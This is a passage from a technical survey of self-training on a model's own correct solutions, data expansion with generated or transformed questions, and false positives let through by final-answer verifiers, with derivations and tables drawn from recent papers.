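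Training on its own correct solutions raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 35.9% to 41.7% but left the 33-billion-parameter model at about 54.5%. The larger model solved the training questions in 89 of 100 attempts, but it produced only 2.8 distinct solutions per question, compared with 5.3 for the smaller model. Yuan and colleagues conclude that it had largely memorised the human solutions. A model first fine-tuned on a handful of expert solutions could likewise end up reciting them. Pooling solutions from four models of 7 and 13 billion parameters brought the smaller model to 49.3%, more than twice the gain from its own solutions. The extra gain may come partly from the larger models' better reasoning, not only from greater variety.

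*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this method, called ReST-EM, on Google's PaLM 2 models. In each of up to three rounds, the model generated 32 solutions for each of 7,500 MATH problems and 64 for each of 2,342 introductory programming exercises from the APPS collection. On MATH, the larger model reached 41.0% accuracy after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%, so new samples from an improved model helped slightly more than extra samples from the old one. On the programming exercises, a second round lowered test accuracy while training accuracy kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model overfit to the small number of problems. That risk would be greater with a set of 50 problems.

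Singh and colleagues also compared the model's solutions with human ones. They took about 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved at least once and trained one copy of the model on the human solution to each, and another copy on one randomly chosen solution by the model. The copy trained on the model's solutions did better. The researchers suggest that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would normally write. This can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller PaLM 2 also learned more from the larger model's solutions than from human ones. Generated solutions may spell out steps that people skip. The comparison leaves out a third of the problems because the model never solved them, and only human solutions are available for those.

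### The distribution that training aims at

Let $\pi_0$ be the model that writes the chains, and let $p(x)$ be its success rate on question $x$, which is the total probability of all chains that the verifier would accept. Keeping only accepted chains is equivalent to sampling from

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\mathbb{1}[y \text{ accepted}]}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\mathbb{1}[y \text{ accepted}].$$

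The distribution $q(y \mid x)$ is the model's own distribution without the rejected chains, scaled up so that the probabilities sum to one. SFT on many samples from $q$ minimises $-\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. That sum equals $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ plus a constant, so the minimum is at $\pi_\theta = q$.

Suppose a model can write only three reasoning chains for a question: a correct one with probability 0.3, another correct one with probability 0.1, and a wrong one with probability 0.6. The success rate $p(x)$ is 0.4, so the target distribution assigns the two correct chains probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Both probabilities have grown by the same factor, $1/p(x) = 2.5$, so their ratio is still three to one. Training toward this target would raise the less likely chain's probability by that factor even if the chain had reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

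For each training question, the target contains only answers the model could already write, so improvement on new questions has to come from generalisation. If the model has no chance of answering a question correctly ($p(x) = 0$), the target does not exist, so the question contributes nothing. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that refining the algorithm cannot remove this limit, because there is nothing to train on if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

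The procedure is closely related to reinforcement learning. Because $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, the gradient of the success rate is

$$\nabla p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\mathbb{1}[y \text{ accepted}]\; \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The term inside the expectation is the direction in which SFT would move the weights for an accepted chain, and zero for a rejected one. The first step of SFT on all accepted chains is therefore a policy-gradient step, which raises the average success rate, and it uses only the successes. Zelikman and colleagues described STaR in these terms. After that first step, self-training takes many more steps on the same chains, while reinforcement learning keeps drawing new ones. GRPO also makes failed attempts less likely, whereas self-training discards them. Yu and colleagues describe newer fine-tuning methods that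 use failures, including RIFT, which gives every incorrect chain a fixed negative reward.

Each question's influence on training depends on how the accepted chains are weighted. If every chain has equal weight, training raises the average success rate $p(x)$. Giving every question the same total weight, however many accepted chains it has, divides each question's gradient by its success rate. Since $\nabla p / p = \nabla \log p$, training then raises the average of $\log p(x)$. Davis and Recht derive both results and show that GRPO falls between the two. The last column of the table compares a question with a success rate of 0.05 to one with a success rate of 0.5.

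| Method | Quantity raised | Weight on $\nabla p$ | Weight of the hard question relative to the easy one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every accepted chain counts equally | $p$ | $1$ | 1 |
| GRPO with large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 2.3 |
| Every question counts equally | $\log p$ | $1/p$ | 10 |

Researchers disagree about whether any of the three is better than the others. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue for the logarithm because it makes training on right answers an ordinary maximum-likelihood problem, with the chain as an unobserved intermediate step. It beat GRPO on every task in their reinforcement learning experiments. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of the three, since a model that can reach a success rate of 1 on every question will reach it with all of them. A small model trained for a few epochs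 on hard science problems won't reach that rate, so the weights probably matter there.

### Why easy questions take over

Suppose a laboratory has 50 questions and samples 16 reasoning chains for each. The model's success rate is 0.5 on 20 of the questions, 0.05 on another 20, and zero on the last 10.

| Success rate | Questions | Expected correct chains | Chance that a question is solved at least once |
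|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 160 | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 16 | $1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 56\%$ |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

About 91% of the training chains come from questions the model already solves half the time. About nine of the 20 hard but solvable questions supply no chains. The laboratory paid for 50 expert-checked questions and will train on about 31 of them.

*DART-Math* (2024) measured the same bias in a widely used set of solutions that a model had generated for the MATH training problems. More than half of the problems at the highest difficulty level were missing from the set, and the rest supplied only 10.5% of the solutions, although that level is the largest in MATH. The missing problems may still have been solvable, since the models in that study, given enough attempts, found a correct answer to more than 99% of a sample of MATH test problems.

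### Caps, weights, extra attempts and hints

The simplest way to keep easy questions from dominating the training set is to cap the number of chains per question. Singh and colleagues kept at most 10. In the example above, a cap of 10 would change almost nothing, because an easy question yields only about eight correct chains. A cap of two would leave about 40 chains from the easy questions and 15 from the hard ones. This lowers the share from easy questions from 91% to 73%, but it also shrinks the training set from 176 chains to 55. Even with their cap, Singh and colleagues saw the largest gains on problems that the original model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, not on the hardest ones.

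Reweighting keeps all the chains and gives each question the same total weight. In the example, this lowers the easy share to 64%. It cannot go further, because the unsolved questions still have no chains. With $N$ attempts per question, the weight on a question works out as

$$\frac{1 - (1-p)^N}{p},$$

which follows from a result by Tajwar and colleagues. For $p = 0.05$ and $N = 16$, this gives 11.2, compared with the full $1/p = 20$. The missing 44% corresponds to the chance that all 16 attempts fail. Reweighting also makes the data more fragile. A hard question that was solved at all has 1.4 accepted chains on average, so one lucky guess can have as much influence as eight sound solutions to an easier question.

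More attempts at the hard questions produce new chains but require more computation. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes these attempts in stages, for example 2 at every question, 10 more at those still unsolved and another 100 at those that remain. In the 50-question example, this would solve nearly all of the 40 solvable questions. It would take about 2,500 attempts, including 1,120 at the ten questions the model cannot solve, compared with 800 attempts at a flat rate of 16 per question. Nobody can identify those ten in advance. A question with no success in 16 attempts may still have a success rate of up to about 17%, at the 95% confidence level.

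More varied attempts can also improve the training data. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) adds random vectors to the model's input when sampling solutions to hard problems. This produced correct solutions to more of the problems, and training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on them made it 1.66 percentage points more accurate than ordinary rejection sampling did.

Raising the temperature has had mixed results. Zelikman and colleagues found that it produced more right answers with wrong reasoning and consistently led to worse models. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) found that a temperature of 1.5 helped a modern 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems. The results may differ because a program that passes a full set of tests is less likely to be a lucky guess than a correct choice among five options.

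Of these remedies, only hints can supply chains for questions the model never solves unaided. But a model that reads the answer can write a justification for it, which may skip the step that makes the problem hard. Showing the answer is therefore not equivalent to conditioning on it in probability theory, which would produce chains exactly according to the target $q$, with no failed attempts to discard. When Singh and colleagues tried hints in preliminary experiments, they got many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning, and they left hints out of their method.

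### Loss of variety

Self-training can raise mean@k while pass@k for large $k$ stays flat or even falls. The ideal target would not have this effect because it preserves the proportions among correct chains, which finite samples fail to do. For example, a correct chain with a probability of 1% has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 samples. If it is absent, training shifts probability from it to the chains that did appear, and each further round samples from the narrower model.

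Ordinary self-training achieved very little when Gurung and colleagues tested it on hard programming problems, those that Qwen3-4B solved at most twice in 64 attempts. They sampled four solutions per training problem, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the model on them. On test problems of the same difficulty, pass@1 rose from 0.5% to 0.7%, but pass@64 fell from 21.9% to 19.8%. When they sampled 64 solutions per training problem instead, pass@1 was 1.0% and pass@64 was 21.5%. On the hard problems in two other programming tests, average pass@64 was 5.2% both before training and after training with four samples per problem.

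By contrast, Singh and colleagues found that pass@k rose for every $k$ they measured, usually most at $k = 1$. They started from a model that had only been pre-trained, whereas Qwen3-4B had already been through extensive post-training, which tends to narrow a model's output. That may explain the difference, though the problems also differed in difficulty.

Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, found that training a model on its own correct answers made its answers more varied but less accurate. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,500 GSM8K problems, keeping only the shortest correct reasoning chain out of eight for each problem. Over three runs, pass@1 on new GSM8K problems fell from about 59% to 57%, while the number of different answers per problem increased. Each problem has only one right answer, so the additional answers were wrong.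 On the hardest MATH problems, the trained model's pass@k was 3 to 3.5 points below the original's for $k$ up to 4. Always choosing the shortest chain may have lowered accuracy, but the experiment did not compare this with keeping a random correct chain.

Rath and colleagues also show that pass@k is a poor measure of variety. For a single question it equals $1 - (1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the model's success rate. Two models with the same success rate therefore get the same score, even if one repeats a single correct solution and the other produces five different ones. They recommend measuring variety directly and always including the original model in the comparison.

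Two recent methods change how the model samples, so that the training data contain different approaches instead of repeats of the most common one. Gurung and colleagues asked the model to list several approaches to a problem, then had it write a solution with each approach as a hidden instruction. Another version has the model write a tree of decisions and follow different branches. With four samples per problem, the tree version solved 155 of 1,833 hard training problems, while independent sampling solved 42. After training on correct solutions from the list version, the model's pass@1 on the hard test problems was 4.1% and its pass@64 was 30.2%.

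Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, had the same 4-billion-parameter model write five solutions to each problem in sequence, each time putting the earlier solutions in the prompt and asking for a different one. They then removed the earlier solutions from the prompt and trained on all five, right or wrong. Pass@100 rose by 10.8 to 12.5 points on three programming tests. The gain did not require much data, since training on half of the 164 problems in one test raised pass@100 on the other half from 88.8% to 95.6%. Pass@1 fell by about two points on two of the tests and by more than six on the third.

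Whether this trade-off makes sense depends on how people will use the model. A chemist who asks a question once needs a high pass@1. A high pass@100 is useful when a program can check the attempts, or when reinforcement learning will follow and needs at least one success per group. Gurung and colleagues tested two models after reinforcement learning on hard problems from the two other programming tests. The model first trained on the varied solutions from the tree version reached a pass@64 of 18.0%, compared with 10.9% for the model that started from ordinary self-training.

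### What the filter contributes

If the verifier accepted every chain, $p(x)$ would be 1 and the target $q$ would be the original model. All the new information in the ordinary procedure therefore comes from the filter, and training on unfiltered samples drawn at the usual temperature should change little. Fithian and colleagues confirmed this in a control experiment that trained on five independent, unfiltered solutions per problem. Pass@100 changed by +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 points on the three tests.

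In an experiment with software agents, the filter made a far larger difference. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) had GLM-4.6, a large open-weight model, carry out series of related changes to public software projects. GLM-4.6 also scored each result by comparing it with the developers' actual change, and the filter kept results that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. The team then fine-tuned the model on runs from 1,181 tasks, with and without this filter. The average score over five tests was 0.421 with the filter and 0.205 without it, compared with 0.405 before training.

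The filter prevented a collapse but otherwise added little. The gain over the original model came mainly from SciCode, a test of scientific programming, where the score rose from 0.062 to 0.169. On the other four tests, the filtered model averaged 0.485, slightly below the original's 0.491. The collapse is larger than the theory predicts for a model trained on its own output. Agent runs contain tens of thousands of tokens, and errors from one stage carry over into the next, which may make unfiltered runs unusually harmful. Short scientific questions do not have this structure, so the size of the effect may differ for them.

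Gurung and colleagues, however, found that training on only the incorrect solutions from their list of approaches worked nearly as well as training on the correct ones. On the hard problems, the incorrect solutions gave a pass@1 of 3.3% and a pass@64 of 29.1%, compared with 4.1% and 30.2% for the correct solutions. Both did much better than ordinary self-training on correct solutions. A failed program can still show a sensible approach, and for problems that the model almost never solves, learning to try that approach may help more than another correct solution of the usual kind.

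## What does expanding the data with generated questions add?

Self-training gives a model more solutions, but only to the questions it started with. Data expansion, which means making more training items out of a few, can supply new questions as well. One method is to transform a question so that the answer stays the same or a program can recompute it, which adds a known symmetry to the training data. Another is to have a language model reword questions or source texts, which adds practice in retrieving what a text states. A third is to have a strong model write entirely new questions from a list of topics, which adds knowledge from that model.

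### Transformations with a known answer

Chemists can write ethanol in SMILES notation as CCO, OCC or C(O)C, depending on where they start. If a training set labels CCO as soluble in water, the other two strings can go in with the same label, and no expert has to check them. With $f(x)$ for the right answer to question $x$ and $g$ for a change of notation,

$$f(g(x)) = f(x).$$

Changing units or numbers also changes the answer, but a program can calculate the new one. A first-order reaction with a rate constant of 0.0231 per minute has a half-life of $\ln 2/0.0231 = 30$ minutes. In hours, the constant is 1.386 per hour and the half-life is 0.5 hours. Doubling the constant halves the half-life. One formula can therefore produce any number of variants, as long as the numbers in the written reasoning change too and the values stay physically possible. When Woodward and colleagues first drew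 test values for physics problems at random, many fell outside the physically allowed range.

Language models often treat equivalent notations differently. In *MolecularIQ* (2026), a test of reasoning about molecules, accuracy fell consistently when the molecules appeared in a randomised notation. It also fell when only the numbers that mark the rings changed. Models built for chemistry, tested in *Measuring Chemical LLM robustness to molecular representations*, also struggled to match a molecule's original string with other strings for the same molecule.

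Extra notations help most when there are few molecules. Mick, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Data Fusion and Contrastive Alignment for Unconstrained IR Molecular Structure Elucidation*, trained a specialised model with 33 million parameters to work out a molecule's structure from its infrared spectrum. On a fairly small set of measured spectra, accuracy was much lower without added notations. Accuracy peaked at six notations per molecule and dropped at eight. The drop may be a side effect of the training method, which treats all other items in a batch as wrong matches, even when one of them is the same molecule in another notation. By contrast, *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?* (2026) used about 12 million molecules and found little difference between repeating one notation and generating a fresh one each time.

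Generating more strings for the same molecules doesn't show the model any new chemistry, as *t-SMILES* points out. The method also depends on the variants really having the same property value. *Prediction of Melting Points of Chemicals with a Data Augmentation-Based Neural Network* assigned the same melting point to as many as 50 variants of each compound. Some were tautomers, forms that differ in the position of a hydrogen atom and usually convert into each other, so a shared melting point is reasonable. But for some molecules, the researchers also deleted the information about which side of a double bond a group sits on, which can change the melting point greatly. Maleic and fumaric acid differ only in this respect, and they melt at about 135 °C and 287 °C.

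### Rewording questions and texts

MetaMath, a 2023 project, expanded two sets of mathematics problems by having a language model rephrase them. It also reversed some problems by hiding a number in the question, supplying the original answer and asking for the hidden number. Synthetic continued pretraining, a method from 2024, similarly expands a small set of documents. A stronger model writes many new passages about the things the documents mention and how they are related, and a smaller model trains on those passages.

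A document may state a fact only once and in one direction, so a model that has read "compound X inhibits enzyme Y" may still fail when someone asks what inhibits enzyme Y. A generated passage that starts from the enzyme gives the model practice in retrieving the fact in the other direction. *Automatic Annotation Augmentation Boosts Translation between Molecules and Natural Language* (2025) reworded the written descriptions in ChEBI-20, a set of 33,010 molecules.

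Rewording a question is riskier than changing its notation because no program can confirm that the meaning is unchanged. If rewording drops the words "at constant pressure" from a question about heating a gas, the answer changes and the old answer key is wrong.

The lightest form of rewording adds a phrase to a problem without changing the problem itself. In *Prompting Test-Time Scaling Is A Strong LLM Reasoning Data Augmentation*, Bsharat and Shen (2025) added phrases to 90 problems from the 2022 to 2024 AIME competitions, such as an offer of a $200,000 tip, a threat of a penalty or a request to think step by step. They had DeepSeek-R1 solve each version, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the solutions. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

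| Training set | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 76.4 |
| 90 problems as written | 27.8 | 60.2 |
| 360 items: four added phrases | 35.9 | 80.4 |
| 450 items: the same, plus the originals | 36.9 | 81.0 |
| 900 items: the same, plus variants of the tip | 41.9 | 84.2 |

Training on one solution per problem made the model much worse. With ten solutions per problem, it answered 11 more of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly than it had before training. Its AIME 2024 score rose even more, from 13% to 43%, but this is weak evidence because some of the training problems came from that competition. The phrases leave the problems unchanged, so the larger sets mostly contain more of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the same 90 problems. The gain may therefore come from the extra solutions rather than the phrases.

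### From collected questions to generated ones

Older scientific datasets had generated reasoning but not generated questions. *SciInstruct* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) started with 257,143 questions from textbooks, problem sets and websites, most with an answer but no worked solution. GPT-4 wrote the missing reasoning in up to three stages. It first tried to solve the question. If it failed, it reviewed its mistake and tried again. If it failed again, it tried with the correct answer in the prompt. The final dataset had 254,051 items in physics, chemistry, mathematics and formal proof.

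Training on this set of a quarter of a million items raised the average science score of ChatGLM3, a Chinese open model, from 38.1% to 41.4% at 6 billion parameters and from 43.7% to 45.5% at 32 billion. Llama 3 8B scored 34.5% after training, about the same as the 34.7% it scored without this training when the prompt contained a few worked examples. These models date from 2024, and later teacher models write better reasoning, but the method still needs a large supply of real questions.

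Woodward and colleagues needed none for their training sets in quantum field theory, the theory behind particle physics. They began with a list of 115 topics, each described in a sentence or two, at four levels from advanced undergraduate to postgraduate. The pipeline then worked as follows:

1. A program picks one of the four levels at random, then a topic within it, so that no level dominates. The program combines the topic with a target difficulty: Easy, Medium or Hard.
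2. A large commercial model writes the problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the Easy and Medium sets and Gemini 3 Pro the Hard one. To avoid repetition, the prompt includes short summaries of all earlier problems on the topic and asks for something different.
3. The same model writes a full solution, a Python function that computes the answer, and test inputs within the physically allowed range.
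4. A model grades how well defined the problem is, whether the solution is complete and how well it explains the physics. For Hard problems it also grades the test inputs. Only problems rated "Excellent" on everything go forward.
5. GPT-5 tries to solve the problem. It must succeed on its only attempt for Easy and Medium, or on at least one of three for Hard.

The Python format restricts the problems to those whose answer is a number, a category or a yes or no, because a proof has no output to compare. Most often, the generator kept the form of a known result and made a coefficient in it the answer. A model trained on these problems gets a lot of practice in careful calculation but little in deciding what to calculate.

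| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 1,452 | 1,650 | 1,500 |
| Passed grading | 1,350 | 1,441 | 908 |
| Also solved by GPT-5 | 1,106 | 1,092 | 631 |
| Share kept | 76% | 66% | 42% |

The project cost about $2,500, including roughly $240 for adapting human-written problems into test sets. That is less than a dollar for each generated problem that was kept.

Early in development, fewer than 5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's problems turned out to have an ambiguous statement or a wrong solution. The final check by GPT-5 relies on the two models rarely making the same mistake. Suppose 5% of the solutions are wrong and GPT-5 solves 80% of the sound problems. If GPT-5 reproduces one in 20 of the wrong solutions, about 0.3% of the accepted problems will have wrong answers. If the models share misconceptions and GPT-5 reproduces half of the wrong solutions, the check only reduces the error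 rate from 5% to about 3%. Shared errors are less likely because different companies made the models, but both learned physics from much the same public texts. Grading was even less independent for the Easy and Medium sets, because Gemini 2.5 Pro graded its own work.

The check also discards sound problems that GPT-5 can't solve. Woodward and colleagues accept this loss because such problems would be too hard for a small model anyway. That is reasonable for a 7-billion-parameter student, but nobody can tell from the number of rejected problems how many were faulty and how many were just difficult.

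### When the difficulty labels failed

Problems with a higher target difficulty were harder for the model. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39.4% on Easy problems, 26.7% on Medium and 0.3% on Hard. More advanced topics were not consistently harder, since within the Easy set the model scored highest on postgraduate topics and lowest on advanced undergraduate ones.

One postgraduate problem gives the formula for a collision of four gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Without its constant factors, and with one bracket cancelled, the formula is

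$$A \propto \frac{\langle 12\rangle^3}{\langle 23\rangle\langle 34\rangle\langle 41\rangle}.$$

The task is to find how $A$ changes when every bracket containing a 1 is multiplied by $z$. The numerator is multiplied by $z^3$ and the denominator by $z$, so $A$ is multiplied by $z^2$. Solving this requires counting factors of $z$ but no knowledge of gluons. Woodward and colleagues suspect that when the generator was asked for an easy problem on an advanced subject, it compensated by making the steps trivial, and perhaps did the reverse for elementary subjects. They did not test this explanation, but they ruled out a different mix of task types as the cause. A topic list therefore ensures coverage of subjects but not of the reasoning those subjects usually require. Anyone who wants to train on problems in order of difficulty should measure difficulty by the student model's own success rate.

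Other faults were harder to see, such as notes on conventions that revealed part of the solution. Even so, training on the Easy set also improved the small model's performance on human-written problems.

### Why expansion cannot supply a missing fact

Suppose a chemist has just measured the melting point of a new compound, and the value appears neither in the seed data nor in anything the generator learned from. No generated question can contain it except by luck. Information theory makes this precise. Let $F$ be the unknown fact, $S$ the seed data, $G$ the generator and $D$ the data it produces. $D$ depends on $F$ only through $S$ and $G$, so the information that $D$ carries about $F$ satisfies

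$$I(F; D) \le I(F; S, G).$$

If the right side is zero, so is the left, however large $D$ grows.

The limit applies only to facts that have to come from observation. A model can still derive a consequence of known physics that nobody has written down. An outside check also adds information that was in neither the seeds nor the generator, for example when a laboratory synthesises the compounds a model proposes or a simulation computes a property the model could not work out. GPT-5's check in the quantum field theory pipeline, however, adds only information from another language model.

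Generated questions can pass on knowledge that the generator has and the student lacks. Woodward and colleagues describe training on their problems as an indirect form of distillation, in which the generator's ability in physics limits what the student can learn. A small model that writes its own questions has no stronger generator to learn from, so it only gets more practice with what it has already learned. Expansion should therefore help most in well-documented subjects with few exercises, such as quantum field theory, rather than in a new area of materials science with few published results.

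### More answers, more questions or more real problems

The argument above says what expansion can contain but not how much it is worth. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Generating More Help?*, measured this by holding the real questions fixed. They used 2,010 physics and 1,833 mathematics questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level collection. A larger teacher model answered each question until it had 32 correct solutions, and students of 7 and 8 billion parameters trained on between 1 and 32 of them per question. In physics, one pairing of teacher and student gave these results:

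| Solutions per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 25.1 | 26.0 | 26.5 | 29.1 | 31.1 | 32.7 |

Going from one solution per question to two added 0.9 points, and going from 16 to 32 added 1.6 points, or 0.1 for each extra solution per question. With the weaker of the two teachers, the curves began to flatten at the largest budgets.

Guo and colleagues explain the shape with a simple model. The solutions contain many small skills, and the student learns a skill once it has appeared in the training set at least once. If one round of solutions, meaning one for every question, contains a given skill with probability $q$, the skill is still missing after $r$ rounds with probability $(1-q)^r$. Averaging over skills, with $P_\infty$ for the accuracy the student would reach if it saw everything the teacher can show it on these questions, gives

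$$P(r) = P_\infty - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-q)^r\big] \approx P_\infty - A\,r^{-\alpha}.$$

After 32 rounds, a skill with $q = 0.1$ is missing 3% of the time, but one with $q = 0.01$ is missing 72% of the time. The approximation holds for large $r$ if rare skills follow a power law, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted to the data. Fitted to budgets of up to 16, the curve predicted accuracy at 32 to within 0.45 points on average. A straight line on a logarithmic axis, which has no ceiling, was off by 0.54 points. The measurements therefore confirm diminishing returns but can't show where the ceiling is.

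Comparing results at the same total number of solutions is more useful for choosing between more questions and more solutions per question. The team trained on a quarter, half or all of the real questions, adjusting the number of solutions per question to keep the total fixed. In physics, using all the questions was best at every total. In mathematics, it made no difference when the total was small but was better when the total was large. Using more real questions also helped on a larger set that mixed several sciences.

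Guo and colleagues then had the teacher write new questions based on the real ones, about four times as many as the originals. With the same number of solutions per question, training on the new questions beat training on the originals, but used four times as many examples. When the total number of examples was equal, training on more solutions to the original questions worked better. In studies that don't control for the total number of examples, much of the apparent benefit of generated questions could therefore come from having more training data.

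This result does not show how useful a pipeline like the one for quantum field theory is, because that pipeline generated questions from a topic list, while Guo and colleagues evolved new questions from existing ones. Evolved questions may stay too close to their source. *Loong* (2025) compared several ways of generating advanced physics questions. Questions from Evol-Instruct, a method that also evolves existing questions, had an average similarity of over 0.90 to their seed questions, on a scale where 1 means that the vectors representing the two texts' meanings point in the same direction. Self-Instruct, which shows a model a few examples and asks for new questions, produced questions less similar to the seeds. No one has yet run the equal-cost comparison with questions from a topic list, which is the comparison that matters for a laboratory with 30 problems.

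Greater variety does not reliably help either. Guo and colleagues tried different temperatures, gave the teacher different personas, and selected the solutions that differed most from one another. Each change affected the text as intended, but none consistently improved the student. *SPARQ* (2025) expanded 700 mathematics problems to 10,000, once with plain generation and once with a method that looks for new combinations of skills. The resulting models scored 40% and 39% on MATH, respectively. A model solved most of the generated problems either every time or never, so only a minority were at a useful difficulty, even though the topics varied widely.

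By contrast, *Prismatic Synthesis* (2025) found a strong correlation between performance on new problems and the variety of the training examples, measured by the gradients they produce. Two questions can look different but teach a model the same thing, so variety in gradients may matter more than how different the questions look. Gurung and colleagues also got large gains from varied approaches, but on programming problems that the model almost never solved. Variety may add less on questions that a strong teacher can already answer correctly 32 times.

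How much generated data is useful also depends on the student model. In *Optimsyn* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model stopped improving on most tests at 25,000 to 30,000 generated examples, and at 40,000 it was sometimes slightly worse. A 14-billion-parameter model had its best overall results at 40,000.

### Traces that the generator leaves

Generated questions can contain patterns unrelated to the subject, and a model might learn to use them instead of reasoning. The risk is especially high for multiple-choice questions. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) cites earlier work showing that models learn to eliminate weak wrong options and that generated questions tend to put the right answer in certain positions.

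Xin's own audit covered GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 questions in mathematics, programming and science. To make each question, its makers removed a key passage from a real text and had a language model write plausible but wrong replacements. The right option is the original passage and all the others are generated, so a model that could recognise generated text could pick the right answer without understanding the question.

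To test whether the difference between real and generated options is visible, Xin trained a classifier on five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. Given one of each, the classifier would tell which was which 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On programming questions, it would be right 42% of the time. In the ten programming questions Xin read, every wrong option was the right one with a single symbol changed, such as < to >, so their surface statistics were almost identical.

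A second experiment tested whether a model learns to use the trace during training. Xin trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B on the original questions and another on a version with every option, right or wrong, rewritten by a model. Both copies then answered rewritten test questions, with and without one wrong option restored to its original wording. If the first copy had learned to recognise generated text, restoring the option should have affected the two copies differently. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points for the first copy and 2.7 for the second, so there was no sign that the first had learned this shortcut.

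This is weak reassurance because each copy trained only once, for 60 steps, and they scored 28% and 30% on the original test questions, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Models that had barely learned the task had little opportunity to learn a shortcut either. A difference of 0.6 points on 900 test questions is also well within chance. Problems that require a computed answer, like those in quantum field theory, have no options to compare, so this shortcut isn't available.

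## What does a check on the final answer let through?

A verifier that compares only final answers accepts every chain that ends in the right answer, including chains whose reasoning is wrong or missing, which researchers call false positives. Rejection sampling puts these false positives into the training set along with the sound chains, and SFT trains the model to write both.

### Lucky guesses

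How many accepted chains are lucky guesses depends heavily on the answer format. Suppose a model truly solves a problem in a fraction $s$ of its attempts and guesses in the rest, and a guess is right with probability $g$. The verifier accepts a fraction $s + (1-s)g$ of the chains, and the lucky share of those is

$$L = \frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}.$$

With four options and $s$ = 20%, the verifier accepts 40% of the chains, and half of those are lucky. If the same problems ask for a number that the model would guess correctly 1% of the time, the verifier accepts 20.8% of the chains, and about 4% of those are lucky. The table gives $L$ for easier and harder problems.

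| Attempts truly solved | Yes or no ($g$ = 50%) | Four options ($g$ = 25%) | A number ($g$ = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 1% |
| 20% | 67% | 50% | 4% |
| 5% | 90% | 83% | 16% |

Lucky guesses do the most harm on hard questions, where there are few sound chains to outnumber them. Repeated sampling lets more of them through. If a model can only guess at a four-option question, 16 attempts still yield four accepted chains on average. In the earlier example of a laboratory with 50 questions, the ten that the model never solved added nothing to the training set. If those ten had been four-option questions, they would have added about 40 chains that reached the right answer by luck.

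The laboratory could keep a question only if at least 8 of its 16 attempts pass. That rule would exclude 97% of the four-option questions on which the model purely guesses, but also 72% of those it truly solves in a fifth of its attempts. Asking for the value without options loses far fewer of the questions the model can solve. It doesn't remove every shortcut, because models seldom guess blindly. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for grading the arguments in chains, found models reaching right answers without an argument through keyword matching and recall from memory, among other ways.

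### Right answers from wrong steps

A chain can also contain real work with an error in it and still reach the right answer. Suppose the task is to calculate the heat needed to warm a litre of water from 20 °C to 30 °C. A chain that converts to kelvins by adding 237 instead of 273 still gets a difference of 10 K, so the heat comes out right. In a problem about gas pressure, the same wrong constant would give a wrong answer. Two sign errors in an energy balance can also cancel.

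Testing a formula on several inputs catches some of these cases. If a chain of reasoning ends in $2x$ when the right formula is $x^2$, the answer passes at $x = 2$ but fails at $x = 3$. Woodward and colleagues' grader for quantum field theory typically tries five inputs, so it should reject most numerical coincidences. But the wrong kelvin conversion would pass at any pair of temperatures, and a correct formula that the model remembered and then fitted a derivation to would pass on any input.

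In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such remembered answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning on final answers, and four annotators sorted its false positives in mathematics into six kinds. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. In another 21 cases, which the team calls miracle steps, the right result appeared after a confused or failed derivation, without any steps leading to it.

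The team then made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for other false positives. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen many of these answers in pre-training, but acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. A scientific dataset built from textbook problems would carry the same risk, since the textbook may well have been in the pre-training data.

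### Flawed chains in chemistry and medicine

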